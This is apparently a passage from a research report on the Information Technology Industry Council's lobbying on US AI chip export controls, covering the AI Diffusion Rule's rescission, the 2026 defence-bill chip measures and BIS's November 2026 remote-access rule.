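None of these documents was a new regulation, but according to WilmerHale, they could still mean that a company needed a licence for a sale that had not required one before. Many export controls depend on what the seller knows, and once BIS had publicly described the risks, a company would find it harder to claim ignorance. For ITI's members, the announcement removed the caps but made some individual sales riskier. BIS also issued this guidance without the advance public comment that ITI had wanted for the original rule.

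Some who wanted strict controls on China criticized the decision. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, complained in *Trump Administration Discards Proposed Framework for Preventing Diversion of AI Tech* (2025) that the administration had offered no clear alternative, but accepted that the rule's rigidity would have held back allies and partners.

### Whether BIS adopted ITI's arguments

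BIS gave three main reasons on 13 May, and each resembles something ITI had said or signed.

| BIS's reason | Closest argument from ITI | Others who argued similarly |
|---|---|---|
| The rule would have stifled American innovation | Oxman's January letter warned of harm to US leadership in AI, as Freifeld reported | TechNet, SIA, McCormick and Franklin |
| It would have burdened companies with new requirements | The December coalition letter called compliance costly and impractical | TechNet, SIA |
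| It would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by making them "second-tier" | The December coalition letter predicted that partners would resent the caps | SIA, McCormick and Franklin |

ITI's arguments match the reasons given for the rescission less closely than they appear to. Only the first argument is known to come from ITI acting alone, and it is so general that almost any opponent of the rule would have made it. The third reason is about the tiers, which ITI had not criticised directly.

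BIS's release also left out the two arguments most clearly attributable to ITI, which concerned the lack of a proposed rule and the danger of losing the market to foreign competitors. If BIS had taken its case from ITI, the release would probably have included at least one of them.

BIS's complaint about stifled innovation and burdensome requirements more likely came from the White House, whose January statement it closely follows. That statement said that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" would stifle private innovation, and SIA quoted it back to the administration in April. The associations were fitting their arguments to the new president's stated policy, so their agreement with BIS in May does not show who persuaded whom.

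### Other explanations for the decision

The change of president probably mattered most to the rescission. ITI and its allies had made much the same case to Biden's officials in December and January as they made through May, but those officials published the rule anyway. In his statement, Kessler presented the decision as a rejection of Biden's AI policies.

Still, a new president did not guarantee the rescission. The administration waited almost four months to act, and it was willing to restrict chip sales elsewhere. Wccftech reports that the administration told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, a requirement Nvidia expected to cost it $5.5 billion. This also suggests that Nvidia's lobbying did not by itself decide policy, since the company got what it wanted on worldwide caps but not on China.

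A preference for deals with individual governments would explain both decisions. Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*, another law firm's analysis, says the administration had signalled interest in such deals, and Kessler spoke of sharing American technology with "trusted foreign countries". The rule let Washington at most double a middle-tier country's cap in return for security assurances, so without it American negotiators could offer more and set their own terms. Steptoe also cautioned that a patchwork of deals could make it easier to divert chips to China.

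The effect of pressure from Congress is harder to assess. McCormick and Franklin wrote only a week before the plan became public, when officials may already have decided. Ricketts' request matched the result most closely, and the administration had some reason to listen to him as a Republican senator. The letters at least showed officials that members of their own party would support a withdrawal.

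*BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), by the law firm Wiley, describes considerable pushback from US allies as well as American industry. The allies' objections fit BIS's complaint about damaged relations better than anything ITI wrote alone. Some supporters of export controls also disliked the rule's design. In a letter to Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio about the risk of AI infrastructure moving abroad, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, defended export controls in general but wrote that critics had "rightfully" attacked the rule's complexity.

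The rule had so many opponents that the administration would probably have dropped it even without ITI's involvement. ITI's most plausible contribution was helping to organise opposition before the rule came out. TechNet carried some of the coalition's arguments to the new Commerce Secretary. Crediting ITI with more would require firmer evidence, such as a BIS document citing its views or an official's account of a meeting that changed the agency's position.

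## ITI's position on what should replace the rule

ITI does not appear to have published a plan for replacing the AI Diffusion Rule. The best evidence of what it wanted is what it told Congress about other export-control proposals, mainly in three texts that it issued alone:

- ITI (2025) wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress on 8 September 2025, in a letter that Oxman signed.
- Mike Flynn argued against a chip-tracking bill in March 2026, in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*.
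- Flynn testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June 2026.

None of them mentions the AI Diffusion Rule. They deal mostly with chips reaching China, with little on how many chips friendly countries should be able to buy.

### What ITI supported

ITI's most consistent request was for more BIS funding. In 2025 Oxman backed the administration's proposal to raise the agency's budget by $122 million. Congress added $44 million, a little over a third of the proposed increase. In June 2026 Flynn asked for another $215 million, a 90% increase, and endorsed five House bills to strengthen the agency. These requests fit the December 2024 coalition letter, which expressed doubt that BIS could run a worldwide licensing system. Better funding would also help ITI's members. Flynn warned that slow licensing makes foreign customers reconsider buying American technology.

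ITI also wanted tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, if allies adopted them too. Flynn explained that companies in allied countries can sell China equipment that US companies cannot, because American rules are stricter. This includes deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon and which China uses to make AI chips. American restrictions therefore reduce US toolmakers' sales without stopping China from buying this kind of equipment. This is ITI's clearest request for more control, though the new limits would fall mainly on its members' foreign competitors.

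Flynn supported the American AI Exports Program, a Commerce Department effort to promote sales of American AI technology abroad. He asked Congress to write it into law by passing H.R. 6996, the Full AI Stack Export Promotion Act. He argued that foreign sales pay for research at home, and cited an industry figure that about three quarters of US semiconductor sales in 2023 were outside the country. That figure covers every kind of chip. Sales of AI chips probably depend less on foreign buyers, because more than half of AI data-centre capacity was in the United States, according to the data CSIS cited.

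No other ITI comment on the programme has been found. Flynn's short passage on it does not cover which countries should qualify or what security conditions they should meet. ITI thus left open what a country in the old middle tier would have to do to buy chips in large quantities, which was the main question for any replacement rule.

### What ITI opposed

In his 2025 letter, Oxman objected to three bills, including the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. He called it overly broad and said it would strain BIS further. Congress left the act out of that year's defence bill.

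He was less absolute about the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to customers who use chips over the internet. He warned that it could make American companies less competitive, but asked Congress to focus it more narrowly on concerns such as computing power and malicious cyber activity. He said a version from Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had made some improvements.

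ITI's longest argument was against the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track exported AI chips. It expected Chinese companies to advertise their chips as tracking-free, leaving buyers in friendly countries to choose between a faster American chip and a Chinese one that seemed more private. In DQIndia, Flynn added that the latest draft raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", which he took to mean reporting to the government on what customers run on their chips.

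ITI offered little evidence that tracking would reduce sales. Oxman wrote of "strong indications" but cited none. Flynn told the Senate that the European Union, fearing an American "kill switch", was considering a proposal to assess its reliance on foreign cloud services. But the EU was considering it before any tracking law existed. The example shows that some allies already distrust American technology, but it is hard to tell from it how much a tracking requirement would add to that distrust.

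ITI's position on this bill seems to have hardened. In 2025 Oxman objected to the bill "in its current form" and supported a government study of location verification, which the administration had proposed in its AI Action Plan. Flynn did not mention a study in either of his 2026 texts. He accepted that companies might have commercial reasons to verify where their chips are, but opposed any government mandate.

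Flynn also argued generally against writing export controls into statute, saying that Congress should give BIS direction and resources instead of setting technical limits for years ahead. The AI Diffusion Rule illustrates the problem, because its caps would have allowed fewer chips as each chip got faster, and a figure is harder to update in statute than in a regulation. But ITI was also defending the agency that had issued that rule without first publishing a proposed rule. Companies had more opportunity to argue against these bills, which went through months of public committee work, than they had before BIS issued the rule.

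### The three bills of 2026

By the summer of 2026, ITI was facing three bills that senators planned to attach to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, gives their terms as of early December:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The bill also covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres.
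- Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would have to make companies track where their exported advanced AI chips are, or else monitor inventories of them.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their own controls.

Supporters mainly argued that the United States could lose its lead in chips. FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026) said in June that China was catching up through smuggling, remote access to chips, and domestic production that weak allied controls made possible. Three conservative groups made a similar case in August in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*, adding that advanced computing is critical to American intelligence and cyber-warfare.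 According to Curi, supporters also wanted controls that would last. BIS can loosen a regulation, and in May 2025 it had used a press release to stop enforcing one. Supporters therefore saw the permanence that Flynn objected to as an advantage.

Both parties backed the bills. American Compass, another of the three conservative groups, reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January and the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 in March. The second vote came shortly after Flynn's article.

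Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology responded to ITI's commercial argument by saying that the Chip Security Act would make American chip companies more competitive, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026). The six companies had an interest in a law that requires tracking, just as ITI's chip-selling members had an interest in avoiding its costs.

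On 3 September 2026, ITI sent its letter asking Congress to drop the three bills. Curi reports that ITI said the bills would hurt American dominance in global markets and called 18 months "an eternity". She describes the 18 months as a review period, but Faisal later reported that it is the length of the ban on the most powerful chips, and that the congressional review is a separate 30 days. An ITI spokesperson said the letter demonstrated support "across the technology and broader business sectors", which suggests that other organisations may have signed it, though Curi attributes it only to ITI.

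ITI's opposition to the MATCH Act is its hardest position to reconcile with its other statements, because Flynn had asked for allied controls on chipmaking machines less than three months earlier. ITI may have objected to the bill's method, since the bill would give allies a deadline, while Flynn wanted the US to work out common controls with them. But he also said that differences between American and allied rules were already helping China, and he did not explain how the US should persuade reluctant allies.

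### Anthropic's resignation

Anthropic, which had supported the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, told ITI that it was leaving because of the letter. Curi reported the decision on 8 September 2026. ITI did not dispute the reason, but its spokesperson said "our membership is aligned" against the bills.

Anthropic was an ITI member during at least part of the campaign. When Flynn testified against the Chip Security Act in June, he cited Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an example of ITI members' work on cybersecurity. In the 2025 letter, ITI had described itself as "consensus-driven" and said that the letter gave its members' collective opinions and "not the position of any one company". ITI's use of "consensus" therefore allows for disagreement by a leading member. The spokesperson claimed that the membership was aligned after Anthropic, the best-known dissenter, had decided to leave.

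The later behaviour of Nvidia, which has much more at stake in chip sales, also suggests that the September letter may be a poor guide to what members thought by December. On 30 November, according to Faisal, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign "neocloud" customers, which rent out AI computing power, to use software that can track its chips for US government audits. Three days later, at a Senate hearing, Senator Jim Banks accused Nvidia's Jensen Huang of now favouring legislation that the company had spent $5 million to fight. Nvidia was under pressure over smuggling, so it may have had little choice. Still, the largest seller of AI chips was preparing to impose a form of the tracking that ITI had said would drive customers away.

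### Where the defence bill stands

The House passed its version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212, according to Williams's *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026). That month the Senate's managers agreed to include the three export-control bills in the Senate version. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed the three bills, although Curi wrote in September that the White House had given technical help before the Senate included them.

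ITI's request appears to have failed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed adding the bills. Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text, and none of the three bills was law.

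### The rule of November 2026

In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promised a replacement rule. The nearest thing to one was an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which BIS published on 19 November 2026 and which took effect the same day.

The rule's main new control applies to data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. BIS had said in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore legally rent one in Malaysia.

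BIS now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide significant computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, the same places that made up the AI Diffusion Rule's bottom tier. BIS will consider applications case by case, and it exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

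Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP. At about 15,830 TPP for each H100, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 760 chips

This is less than half of what a single buyer could have received each year under the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders. An operator must also add together data centres it has linked to work as one. If a data centre starts serving such companies above the threshold after receiving its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one.

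BIS also began to require a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries. Chips going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements. Oracle's planned data centres in Malaysia, which CSIS had expected to exceed the old 7% limit, could therefore receive chips without a licence under this part of the rule, but a Japanese or German cloud company building there would need one.

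BIS formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement, country caps and control on closed model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. It also restored the pre-2025 licence requirements for China, parts of the Middle East and other restricted destinations.

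### How the new rule compares with ITI's demands

| Demand | Who made it | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No country caps | ITI and four other associations, December 2024 | Met |
| No overly broad, unilateral controls | ITI alone, September 2025 | Partly met |
| No measures that alienate trading partners | ITI and four other associations, December 2024 | Partly met |
| A proposed rule first | ITI alone and both coalitions, December 2024 and January 2025 | Not met |

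ITI got more of what it wanted on caps than on any other issue. BIS now sets no limit on how many chips a country may receive or on the share of its computing power that an American company may place abroad. The 12 million TPP figure is a threshold for needing a licence, and it covers only computing power that goes to companies from the embargoed countries and Macau.

The new rule is also much narrower. A company in Poland or Portugal, which the AI Diffusion Rule had put in the middle tier, can again buy advanced chips for ordinary use without a licence. But the data-centre control applies worldwide, and suppliers have to investigate their customers' customers and check for indirect Chinese ownership. The numerical threshold and the exemption for recommender systems give companies some of the precision that Oxman asked for on remote access in 2025. Morrison Foerster still advised companies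 to consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centres. The US imposed the rule without the allied agreement that ITI preferred.

Fewer trading partners now have reason to complain, though BIS publicly named five of them as diversion risks. Four are in Southeast Asia and one is in Latin America, regions where the December 2024 coalition had expected the caps to cause resentment. BIS also warned that it might impose import restrictions or tougher export controls on countries that tolerate evasion. The exemption for American companies could add to the resentment, because a Brazilian data-centre operator needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same city can receive without one.

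BIS gave companies less time to comply than it had in January 2025. The Biden administration had allowed 120 days, but most of the new requirements applied immediately, apart from the 90 days for existing data-centre services and a 30-day allowance for some shipments already on their way. BIS again used an interim final rule, and Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that it again relied on the 2018 export-control law to skip prior comment.

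It is unclear whether officials consulted companies privately. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and it does not mention industry. Morrison Foerster says lawyers and companies had generally anticipated some of the changes but not others, so any consultation was probably incomplete.

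As of early December 2026, no ITI response to the new rule has been found. ITI objected to an interim final rule in January 2025 before BIS released it, so its silence now is notable, but it is not evidence of approval. The new rule gives American cloud companies an advantage in five countries while making it harder for chipmakers to sell to local buyers there, so ITI may need time to agree on a position. It can file comments until 19 January 2027.
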